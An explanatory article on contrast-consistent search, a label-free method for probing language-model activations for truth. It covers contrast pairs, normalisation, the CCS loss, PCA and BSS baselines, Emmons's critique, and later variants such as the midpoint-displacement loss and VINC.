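# Contrast pairs as the source of accuracy in contrast-consistent search

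## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) answers yes-no questions from the internal state of a language model. It uses neither the model's written answers nor any examples that a person has labelled correct or incorrect. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year. The method writes each question twice, once with each possible answer, and then trains a small classifier to give the two versions opposite verdicts. Since 2023, researchers have argued over which of those two steps explains its accuracy.

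### The problem

A language model can output false text for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned. If it learns by imitating human writing, it may repeat common misconceptions. If its developers reward it for engagement, it may produce compelling but false text. Human ratings only partly help, because raters reward errors they cannot detect. Burns and colleagues argue that larger models alone probably won't fix this, since the problem comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities. They also argue that the same training can lead a model to represent truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks, so a model's internal representations may contain the truth even when its output is false.

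The usual way to get an answer from a model is zero-shot answering, which means asking it the question and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues mostly use a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold until each answer gets half of the predictions. Both versions rely on the model's output, so any errors in the output carry over.

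Another option is to read the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at a given layer and token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier, here usually linear, that takes an activation as its input. A supervised probe learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. This works well where such labels exist, but Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give several reasons why they may not. The people writing the labels may be biased or may not know the answers. Human labels may also make it hard to tell a model's own knowledge from its representation of what humans know.

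CCS tries to find a model's judgments in its activations without using labels. It can only find information that the activations already contain, so Burns and colleagues assume that a supervised probe would reach high accuracy on the same activations. This requires that the model can judge the question and does so while processing the text. They tested the method on six models from 2019 to 2021 (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or choosing the likelier ending of a story.

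### Two texts for one question

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, write out the two texts that CCS makes from it:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes."
- "Are cats mammals? No."

A contrast pair is two texts that are identical except that they give opposite answers to the same question, so one is true and the other false. Whoever builds the pair doesn't need to know which is true. For example, the question "Is 22+59=237?" yields one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and the "no" text is the true one. Any two answers that exclude each other will do. For the movie review "I loved this movie.", the two texts end in "positive" and "negative".

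The model then processes each text separately. Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token, in most of their experiments from the last layer, without changing the model. The activation is called φ⁺ for the "yes" text and φ⁻ for the "no" text, and each is a list of a thousand or more numbers. The proposed answer has to be in the text that produces the activations. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each consist of an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes it. When the researchers wanted activations from the encoder, they had to feed it the proposed answer along with the question. Otherwise the encoder would have received the same input twice and produced identical activations.

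### Taking out the word "yes"

The two activations for the cat question differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and one text is true and the other false. The probe should detect only the second difference, but the first is probably larger and certainly easier to find. A probe that output 1 for every text ending in "yes" and 0 for every text ending in "no" would be perfectly confident and consistent, but useless, because it would give the same answer to every question.

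Burns and colleagues deal with this by separate normalisation. They average the activations of all the "yes" texts in the dataset to get a mean μ⁺, average those of all the "no" texts to get a mean μ⁻, and subtract each mean from its own group:

z⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺

z⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

To illustrate the effect, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation. The first is 5 after "yes" and −5 after "no", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one.

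| Text | Activation | Mean of its group | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes. | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No. | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes. | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No. | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

Subtracting each group's mean has removed the word and kept the truth value. Subtracting one common mean from all four texts would have left the fives in place, because that mean is (0, 0). The truth value remains because half of the "yes" texts are true, so it averages to zero within each group. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in every dataset, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later examined the importance of this balance.

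Real models don't store the word and the truth in two separate coordinates, but the subtraction works the same way on any two directions that add together. It removes whatever all the "yes" texts have in common, does the same for the "no" texts, and keeps anything that varies from question to question. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, as do Fry and colleagues, who divide each set by its standard deviation. The original paper treats the choice of scale as less essential than subtracting the means.

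The pair difference, z⁺ − z⁻, is the normalised activation of the "yes" text minus that of the "no" text. In the invented model, it is (0, 2) for the cat question and (0, −2) for the sum, so the sign of its second coordinate already gives the answer.

### The probe and its loss

In a real model nobody knows in advance where to look, and this is what the probe has to learn. It has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

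p = σ(θᵀz + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here θ is the list of weights, which one can also picture as a direction in activation space. The output p is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. The probe gives one probability for each of the two cat texts, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no".

Training adjusts θ and b to make a loss as small as possible. The loss has two terms for each pair:

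consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one of the two texts gets a probability near zero. The full CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs. A few possible outputs for the cat question show why the method needs both terms.

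| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Consistency alone is not enough, because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. Confidence alone fails too, since a probe could satisfy it by calling every text false. Burns and colleagues also read the confidence term as a second rule of logic, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. The 0.4 row shows the lowest loss a probe can reach while ignoring its input. Setting both probabilities to the same value p turns the loss into p² + (2p − 1)², which is smallest at p = 0.4. Fabien Roger, who reran and extended the original experiments, uses the resulting loss of 0.2 as a yardstick in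 the 2023 post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

Training is quick because only the probe's weights change. Burns and colleagues start from a random direction, run 1,000 passes over the data, and repeat this ten times. They keep the run with the lowest loss, so choosing a run needs no labels either.

The authors chose this loss because they expected truth to be one of the few features inside a language model that flip under negation. A clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its correct answer, whereas a feature such as "this text is about animals" has the same value for both cat texts. A probe that tracked that feature would give p⁺ and p⁻ the same value, so its loss on that pair would be at least 0.2. Probes that track topic, length or writing style should have a high loss for the same reason. If truth is nearly the only feature that gives a low loss,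 then searching for consistency amounts to searching for truth.

Laurito and colleagues observe that at least two directions satisfy the loss: the one that represents truth, and the one that represents the difference in wording between the "yes" and "no" texts. The loss does not distinguish between them, so the original method uses normalisation to remove the wording direction before training. Finding the truth direction therefore depends partly on how the data is prepared.

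### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, CCS has two estimates of whether the answer to the cat question is "yes". One is p⁺ and the other is 1 − p⁻. Training only encourages these to agree, so Burns and colleagues take their average:

0.5·(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

When p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85. Averages above 0.5 count as one answer and those below as the other.

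Fry and colleagues show that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so this happens exactly when θᵀz⁺ + b is larger than θᵀz⁻ + b. The constant b cancels, which leaves

θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻) > 0

The trained probe therefore classifies each question only by its pair difference. For this to work, the step from the "no" text to the "yes" text must point one way when "yes" is correct and the other way when it isn't. True and false texts don't have to fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

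Fry and colleagues also recommend against reading the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from 2020, using the BoolQ dataset of yes-no questions. The probe on the encoder gave much more confident outputs than the probe on the decoder, but its accuracy was only 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder. (The decoder figure is inflated because UnifiedQA was trained on BoolQ.) A probe can therefore give confident outputs, which is half of what the loss rewards, while being barely more accurate than chance.

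The procedure does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes". Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and constant turns every p into 1 − p. This flips every answer but leaves the loss unchanged for any pair whose two probabilities add up to one. Burns and colleagues therefore score both possibilities against the correct answers and report the higher accuracy. A probe that gets 30% of the questions right is thus reported at 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. As Roger points out, this takes one bit of information from the test labels. That is very little, but it makes the reported accuracy of a supposedly label-free method depend on labels.

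The original paper describes a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the false one, though its reported accuracies do not use it. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" into different groups. Then one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group the probe assigns that statement to is the false one. This works only if the model can also judge compound statements.

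### Which part produces the accuracy

CCS first builds and normalises contrast pairs, then trains a probe with the consistency and confidence losses. Both steps use the idea of negation, and either could explain why the method works. The argument about animals and writing style applies to the pairs as well as to the loss, because a feature with the same value in both texts cancels in the pair difference before any training. If this cancellation accounts for most of the method's accuracy, almost any reasonable way of choosing a direction should succeed afterwards.

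In the original paper, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot answering. This comparison cannot show whether the paired activations or the loss accounts for the difference, because zero-shot answering uses neither. A more informative test keeps the pairs and replaces the loss.

The most important replacement is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. If many people are plotted by height and arm length, the points form a stretched cloud. Its long axis, which corresponds roughly to overall size, is the first, or top, principal component. Burns and colleagues' method, CRC-TPC, applies PCA to the pair differences and classifies each question by which side of zero it falls on along the top component. In the invented model, the differences (0, 2) and (0, −2) vary only in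 the second number, so PCA would find the truth direction. In a real model, it will do so only if the pair differences vary more with truth than with anything else. The method uses no labels for training and has no explicit term for consistency.

Such results should fall between those of two other probes, one random and one supervised. A random probe has untrained weights, so it shows how much accuracy comes from the pairs and the sign choice without any search. Fry and colleagues average the accuracy of ten such probes, while Roger uses the random weights from which CCS would have started. Since the sign choice turns every score below 50% into one above it, this baseline is above chance. A supervised probe on the same pairs shows roughly how much a linear classifier can extract when it has the labels. Burns and colleagues use logistic regression for this and treat it as a ceiling.

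The reverse test, keeping the loss and removing the pairs, is impossible because both terms of the loss contain p⁺ and p⁻ and can't be computed without a pair. Researchers can change how they build the pairs, or train a different kind of probe on single statements, but they can't run CCS on single statements to see how much of its accuracy remains. If PCA matches CCS on the same pairs, this particular loss is unnecessary once the pairs exist. Consistency may still play a part, because PCA on pair differences also starts from two opposite answers to one question.

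## The original comparison with PCA and its 2023 reinterpretation

In the paper that introduced CCS, Burns and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that used the same pair differences but replaced the CCS loss. Both came within about one percentage point of CCS's accuracy on average. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is easy to find inside language models. In May 2023, the machine learning researcher Scott Emmons argued from the same results that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's accuracy.

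### The setup

The researchers tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets, which they turned into two-choice questions. Movie reviews were already labelled positive or negative, but news articles in the AG-News dataset can have any of four topics, so the researchers offered the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one in random order. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (COPA, a test of causal reasoning, has only 500), balanced the correct answers, then trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the other 40%. They wrote each question in about nine ways because a model's accuracy can change a lot with the wording of a prompt.

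All methods used the last token's activation in the last layer. For the models with both an encoder and a decoder, the researchers tried CCS on each half and kept the one where it generally reached the lower loss. This was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. The two simpler methods used the same half, so the CCS loss had partly determined which activations they used. The comparison can't show how much this affected the results.

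### A second baseline

Burns and colleagues point out that the first of the simpler methods, PCA on pair differences, has a weakness because it relies on variance. A network can store one feature with large values and another with small ones, and its later layers can compensate for the difference. A feature with high variance is therefore not necessarily important to the model.

Their other baseline, bimodal salience search (BSS), ignores scale. It looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. Each question gets a score s = θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻), and the search adjusts θ to minimise

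L(θ) = [var(s where s < 0) + var(s where s ≥ 0)] / var(all s)

The ratio is small when the scores on each side of zero are close together and the two sides are far apart. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the ratio, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

The two baselines can disagree. Suppose, for example, that four questions have the pair differences (−9, 2), (−3, −2), (3, −2) and (9, 2). The second number is positive when "yes" is correct, and the first reflects something unrelated to truth.

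| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 45 | 4 |
| BSS loss | 0.4 | 0 |
| Questions classified correctly | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

PCA picks the first number because it varies more, and does no better than chance. BSS picks the second, where the scores form two perfect groups. In practice, BSS starts from 20 random directions, improves each one for 20 passes over the data and keeps the direction with the lowest loss. Like PCA, BSS uses no labels and has no consistency term.

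### Results by model

The figures below are from the paper's current version, dated March 2024. They are percentages of correct answers, averaged over all datasets and prompts, and the mean excludes T0.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
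| PCA on pair differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| BSS | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS has the highest mean of the three methods that use pairs without labels, but it leads PCA by only 1.1 points. The supervised probe leads CCS by 12.5 points, so labels make a much larger difference than the choice among the three unsupervised methods.

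CCS's average lead over PCA is small largely because of RoBERTa, where PCA beats CCS by 3.6 points and CCS does worse than calibrated zero-shot answering. On each of the other four models included in the average, CCS beats PCA by 0.9 to 3.3 points, with a mean of 2.2. BSS does better than CCS on half of the models (RoBERTa, GPT-J and T0).

PCA does worst on T0, where it scores 65.3% against 77.6% for CCS. T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, and its zero-shot accuracy of 90.5% equals that of the supervised probe. Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the averages because its training would make the comparison with zero-shot answering unfair. This is a weaker reason to exclude T0 when comparing CCS with PCA, since neither method uses the model's own answers. Including T0 would bring the means to about 72.3% for CCS, 69.3% for PCA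 and 71.6% for BSS, and would widen PCA's deficit to CCS from 1.1 points to 2.9.

This still doesn't show that the consistency loss is necessary for T0. BSS reached 79.0% on the same pair differences without that loss, so the relevant information could be found there without it. The failure on T0 came from picking the direction with the most variance.

Some of the smaller gaps may also be noise. The test sets contain 3,800 questions in total, from which the authors calculate a standard error of at most about 0.8 points for each average accuracy. They use it to test the 4-point lead of CCS over zero-shot answering, which is clearly significant, but they don't report a test of CCS against PCA or BSS. If the accuracies of CCS and PCA were independent, the standard error of their difference could be as large as 1.1 points, which is the same size as CCS's lead. Both methods answered the same questions,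 so a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.

CCS accuracy is slightly more stable across prompts, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for PCA, 3.7 for BSS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering. These figures measure sensitivity to wording, not uncertainty in the means.

BSS and PCA, two baselines that don't use the CCS loss, also share much of CCS's resistance to misleading prompts, which the original paper presented as one of the method's main advantages. The researchers placed a list of absurd answers before each question, including one that names Abraham Lincoln as president in 1955. On UnifiedQA, this lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% and BSS from 80.0% to 83.4%, while PCA fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. It isn't clear that the false answers caused the drop in zero-shot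 accuracy, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect.

### Truth as a salient feature

Burns and colleagues conclude from these results that truth is often a "salient" feature of a model's activations, or one that is relatively easy to find. They reason that the normalised activations in each pair should differ mainly in something related to truth. PCA succeeds when that difference has high variance, and BSS succeeds when it divides the questions into two clear groups. They suggest that this may help explain why CCS works without labels.

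"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" offers a second piece of evidence for salience, which is that CCS needs little data. The researchers trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, averaging the results over 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but CCS could often do well with few, and sometimes with only one. The results with one pair varied widely between datasets.

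That result fits the view that the pairs matter more than the loss. With one training pair, the loss is close to zero for any probe that confidently labels the two texts as opposites. A probe with a thousand or more weights can do this along a huge number of directions, most of which have little to do with truth. If training still tends to find a useful direction, then truth probably accounts for much of the difference between the two texts' activations.

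However, "one pair" understates how much information the experiment used. For each dataset and model, the researchers used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that prompt requires labels. Normalisation must also have used more than one pair. With only one, the "yes" and "no" means would equal the activations themselves, and subtracting them would leave only zeros. The means presumably came from a larger set of texts, which supplied a good deal of information beyond the single training pair.

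### Emmons's argument

Emmons wrote his post because other researchers kept telling him that CCS worked by searching for logical consistency, and almost none of them mentioned the pairs. He ran no new experiments, but argued from the original results that the accuracy came mainly from the pairs. Standard unsupervised methods applied to the pair differences find nearly the same answers, so the new loss isn't needed for good accuracy. He compared CCS with "PCA and LDA", but LDA (linear discriminant analysis) needs labels. He meant BSS, which has a similar objective but doesn't need them.

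He also pointed to an older use of the same idea. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. They subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and applied PCA to the differences. One component explained far more of the variance than any other. Other words separated by gender along the direction from "he" to "she".

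Emmons treated this as a source of intuition and had doubts about the evidence. Ten pairs is a small sample, and one of the figures he relied on shows a selection of words with no explanation of how they were chosen. Another important difference between the two cases is that anyone who writes down "she" and "he" knows which word is female, but a person can build a contrast pair without knowing which text is true. Burns and colleagues draw the same comparison in the current version of their paper and note this difference.

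The precedent makes it less surprising that PCA works. If the two members of each pair differ mainly in one respect, such as gender or truth, the pair differences will tend to vary in that respect. That leaves less for a loss designed around the logic of truth to contribute. Emmons also observed that the variance of the pair differences rewards something like confidence and consistency, so PCA may resemble CCS more closely than it first appears.

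### What "97% and 98%" means

Emmons summarised the comparison by saying that PCA and BSS reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. He took his figures from an earlier version of the paper than the one used in the table above. In the first version, from December 2022, Burns and colleagues report means of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for BSS. In the current version, the means are 70.1% and 70.2%.

The revision reports higher accuracy for PCA on every model, with the largest increase on T0, from 58.9% to 65.3%. BSS also improved on every model except T5, where it fell from 69.7% to 67.4%. The CCS and zero-shot rows are identical in both versions. The two versions describe the scaling of the activations differently, but neither explains why the baseline figures changed.

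The larger problem is that Emmons's percentage includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. The questions have two choices and balanced answers, so random guessing gets 50% of them right, which is 70% of CCS's accuracy. A better measure would be the share of CCS's improvement over a baseline that PCA also achieves.

| Starting point | CCS's gain in points | Share PCA keeps, current version | Share PCA keeps, first version |
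|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 71.2 | 98% | 97% |
| Chance (50%) | 21.2 | 95% | 91% |
| Calibrated zero-shot (67.2%) | 4.0 | 73% | 50% |

Emmons's conclusion holds up well when accuracy is measured relative to chance. In both versions, PCA achieves more than nine tenths of CCS's gain over 50%. That baseline slightly favors PCA, because choosing the sign raises even a useless probe's accuracy above 50%, and a higher baseline lowers PCA's share. With a 60% baseline, for example, PCA would achieve 90% of the gain on the current figures.

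Emmons's conclusion looks weaker when CCS is compared with zero-shot answering rather than chance. The original paper's headline result was a 4-point improvement over zero-shot answering, and replacing the loss with PCA loses between a quarter and a half of it. The shortfall is 1.1 points on the current figures and 2.0 on the ones Emmons used, a small difference that changes the share so much only because the whole improvement is small. The paper's own error estimate makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from either figure. The loss explains little of why CCS beats chance, but it may account for part of its advantage over zero-shot answering.

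The experiment changed the learning method but kept the pairs fixed, so it can show that the loss adds little once the pairs exist, but none of these shares measures what the pairs contribute. Measuring that would require a comparable method that reads the activations of single statements, which the table doesn't include. CCS, PCA and BSS also share the separate normalisation, the balanced answers and the choice of layer, any of which could account for part of their similar results. Emmons's claim that the pairs drive the accuracy is a reasonable inference from the table, but the table doesn't establish it.

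### The constant term

Emmons suggested that even the remaining gap might have nothing to do with consistency. CCS learns a constant b along with its weights, while PCA and BSS always divide the questions at zero. If zero is a poor place to divide them, CCS could be ahead only because it can move the boundary. To check this, he proposed comparing the methods by AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks true above false regardless of where the boundary lies. He also proposed giving PCA a better boundary by looking for two clusters in its scores.

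Later reviews of the debate cite no such test, but the algebra rules out the simplest form of the suggestion. Fry and colleagues showed that b cancels out of the final answer, so CCS divides the pair differences at zero, as PCA and BSS do.

The constant could still matter during training, by changing which weights the probe learns. It doesn't have much room to do so. Two sigmoid outputs add up to one only when their inputs are equal and opposite, which for a contrast pair means

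θᵀz⁺ + b = −(θᵀz⁻ + b), or θᵀ(z⁺ + z⁻) = −2b

Normalisation makes z⁺ and z⁻ each average zero over the training data. Averaging the second equation over all pairs therefore gives 0 = −2b, so a probe that is perfectly consistent on its training data must have b = 0. Real probes are only roughly consistent, so b may still affect training slightly, but it is unlikely to explain the gap. The directions the methods find, or chance, are more likely explanations.

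### How researchers received the argument

One researcher who later reviewed Emmons's post wrote that it had lowered their enthusiasm for CCS more than any other post. The reviewer had hoped that if researchers could write the logical properties of truth into a loss function, they might be able to specify other concepts just as precisely. The PCA results suggested that this precision had contributed little. The reviewer was unsure how to interpret the similarity between PCA and the CCS loss, and suggested that a tailored loss might matter more for features whose properties are less like confidence and consistency.

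Another reviewer, writing about the original paper, was also reasonably confident that the pairs were responsible for the accuracy. The reviewer wrote that readers of the abstract and introduction could easily conclude that the consistency loss explained the results, although the paper's own baselines were evidence against this. The reviewer cited a later finding by Google DeepMind researchers that CCS did no better than other unsupervised methods, but still credited the paper with showing that simple techniques could make progress on finding knowledge without labels. The reviewer had run no code and had little experience with probes, so the review is better evidence of how opinion had changed than of why CCS works.

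Emmons had recommended that anyone building on CCS start with PCA on pair differences, partly because it is simpler and can use several components instead of one. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, started there when it developed its own method, VINC-S. Its researchers wrote that CCS results varied widely across runs, datasets and models, and warned that it might take many attempts to get a probe that performs well.

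## Why PCA on pair differences resembles the consistency loss

The main objection to Emmons's argument comes from the resemblance he noticed between PCA and CCS. If PCA already favours consistency, its near-tie with CCS can't show that consistency is unimportant. Emmons credited Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, with showing him the algebra behind the resemblance.

### The variance of a difference

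Pick any direction θ in activation space. Each text then has a score along that direction. Call the score of the "yes" text X = θᵀz⁺ and the score of the "no" text Y = θᵀz⁻. PCA on pair differences looks for the direction of length 1 along which X − Y varies most from question to question. A standard identity splits that variance into three parts:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Write E for the average over all questions. Then Var(X) is E[X²] − E[X]², and Cov(X, Y) is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Separate normalisation has already set the mean of each group to zero, so E[X] and E[Y] vanish, which leaves

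Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squares, E[X²] + E[Y²], grow as scores move away from zero. A sigmoid turns scores far from zero into probabilities near 0 or 1, so the squares reward something like confidence. The product term, −2E[XY], is positive when the two texts of a pair tend to have scores of opposite sign and negative when the signs tend to match, so it rewards something like consistency. EleutherAI compares this to a person's beliefs, where someone who confidently asserts a proposition should rarely assert its negation, so the two credences should be negatively correlated.

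Laurito and colleagues use the same decomposition to reason in reverse, from the loss to the variance. They argue that a probe trained with the CCS loss will favour directions along which the pair differences vary a lot, because a direction with small differences can't satisfy both terms of the loss.

The two objectives are still not equivalent. The consistency loss asks for scores that are equal and opposite, while the product term only asks for opposite signs and keeps growing with the size of the scores. Rearranging the formula makes the difference easier to see:

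Var(X − Y) = 2(E[X²] + E[Y²]) − E[(X + Y)²]

The sum X + Y is zero exactly when the two scores are equal and opposite, so PCA penalises inconsistency. But large scores can outweigh this penalty. That mostly can't happen in CCS, because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Scores of 10 and 100 both give a probability of almost exactly 1, so the loss hardly changes between them.

### Four questions and three directions

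Suppose a dataset has four questions, and "yes" is the correct answer to questions 1 and 3. The model's activations vary along three perpendicular directions.

| Direction | "Yes" scores | "No" scores | E[X²] + E[Y²] | −2E[XY] | Variance of X − Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
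| One-sided feature | 3, −3, −3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Topic has the same value in both texts of each pair, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Without this step, PCA on the eight separate texts would rank topic above truth, because the topic scores are larger.

Subtraction doesn't remove the one-sided feature, which varies among the "yes" texts and is constant among the "no" texts. A model might have such a feature if it stored something like "the answer is yes and the question is long". The feature's pair differences are 3, −3, −3 and 3, so their variance is 9, and PCA picks this direction over the one with variance 4. These differences give the correct answer to two questions out of four, which is no better than chance. The feature isn't consistent either, since the "no" score stays at zero even when the "yes" score changes.

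CCS should pick the truth direction over the one-sided direction because it allows a much lower loss. If the probe multiplies the truth scores by 5, the two texts of each pair get probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss is almost zero. Along the one-sided direction, every "no" text gets the same probability, and no choice of weight and constant brings the loss below about 0.17. That is only slightly better than the 0.2 that a probe can reach while ignoring its input.

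PCA and CCS should therefore agree when the largest variation in the pair differences comes from a feature with roughly equal and opposite values in the two texts. They should disagree when a large feature appears mainly in one of the two texts, as in the example. Their agreement isn't evidence that they have found truth, because any other feature that flips between "yes" and "no" in a way that varies from question to question satisfies both methods equally well.

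The consistency loss is also low along directions where both scores are close to zero, which is a weakness. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, argue that probes should be chosen for relative consistency, meaning that X + Y is small compared with X and Y themselves. One of their methods drops the squares from the PCA objective and keeps only the product term. In the example this gives 2 for truth, −4.5 for topic and 0 for the one-sided feature, so the method picks truth. PCA can also fail outside invented examples. In Llama-2-7b, they found three datasets on which PCA picked a poor direction and CCS didn't.

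### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues built a loss that can move gradually between PCA and something close to pure consistency. They reasoned that CCS needs to push the scores of the two texts apart in order to give them different probabilities. But if both scores lie far out on the same side of zero, the sigmoid gives them nearly the same probability however far apart they are. CCS must therefore balance a large displacement, X − Y, against a small midpoint, (X + Y)/2. Their midpoint-displacement (MD) loss makes the balance explicit:

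L = (λ − 1)·E[(X − Y)²] + λ·E[(X + Y)²]

The direction θ has length 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets before training. At λ = 0, the midpoint drops out and minimising the loss is the same as PCA on pair differences. At λ = 0.5, the squares cancel and leave 2E[XY], so minimising the loss means maximising the product term alone, as Schouten and Bloem later did. Near λ = 1, minimising the loss mostly means making the midpoint small. In the four-question example, the loss is 4λ − 4 for truth and 18λ − 9 for the one-sided feature, so truth has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.36.

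Fry and colleagues tested the loss on five datasets with three models from 2020 and 2021, using 600 questions from each dataset for training and 400 for testing. They chose λ in two ways, once to make the resulting direction as similar as possible to those of 20 CCS probes and once to maximize accuracy on the training questions.

The search for similarity ended at 0.9 or above on every model and dataset. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On average, the MD directions had a similarity of 0.63 to the CCS directions, close to the 0.78 that CCS probes had with one another. The PCA directions had a similarity of only 0.17 to the CCS directions. By this measure, CCS is much closer to a search for small midpoints than to PCA, even though both objectives contain some form of consistency.

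The accuracies, as percentages, have a different pattern.

| Model | CCS | MD, λ matched to CCS | MD, λ chosen for accuracy | PCA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 68.6 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 83.1 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

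PCA leads CCS by about 2 points here, whereas in the original paper CCS led PCA by 2.0 points in the first version and 1.1 in the current one. The accuracy-tuned MD loss leads CCS by 4.5 points, but tuning λ for accuracy requires correct labels, so the method isn't unsupervised, as Fry and colleagues acknowledge.

Three of the twenty combinations of model and dataset account for about four fifths of that lead: BoolQ on the UnifiedQA encoder, and BoolQ and AG-News on DeBERTa. On all three, the search chose λ = 0. The MD loss did well there because the search used labels to select PCA over CCS, not because a mixture of the two objectives improved on both.

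PCA is sometimes less accurate than CCS, though. For Amazon reviews on the UnifiedQA decoder, it reached 76.8%, against 94.0% for CCS. The MD loss reached 94.5% there with λ = 0.71, the value found by the search, so putting weight on small midpoints made up the full difference.

### VINC and VINC-S

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere began a follow-up to CCS that was meant to be more robust. They started from the decomposition of PCA, gave each part its own weight and added further terms. The resulting method is called VINC, short for "variance, invariance, negative covariance". VINC-S adds supervision where some labels exist.

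| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Variance | Scores that spread widely among the "yes" texts and among the "no" texts |
| Invariance | Similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement |
| Negative covariance | Opposite scores for the two texts of a pair |
| Supervision | A large gap between the average scores of true and false texts |

The invariance term comes from another property of truth, that rewording a statement shouldn't change its truth value. When a dataset includes paraphrases, the variance and negative covariance terms use the average activation of each set of paraphrases. Giving these two terms equal weight and the others zero weight is equivalent to PCA on pair differences. Using only the supervised term gives the difference in means, which is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones.

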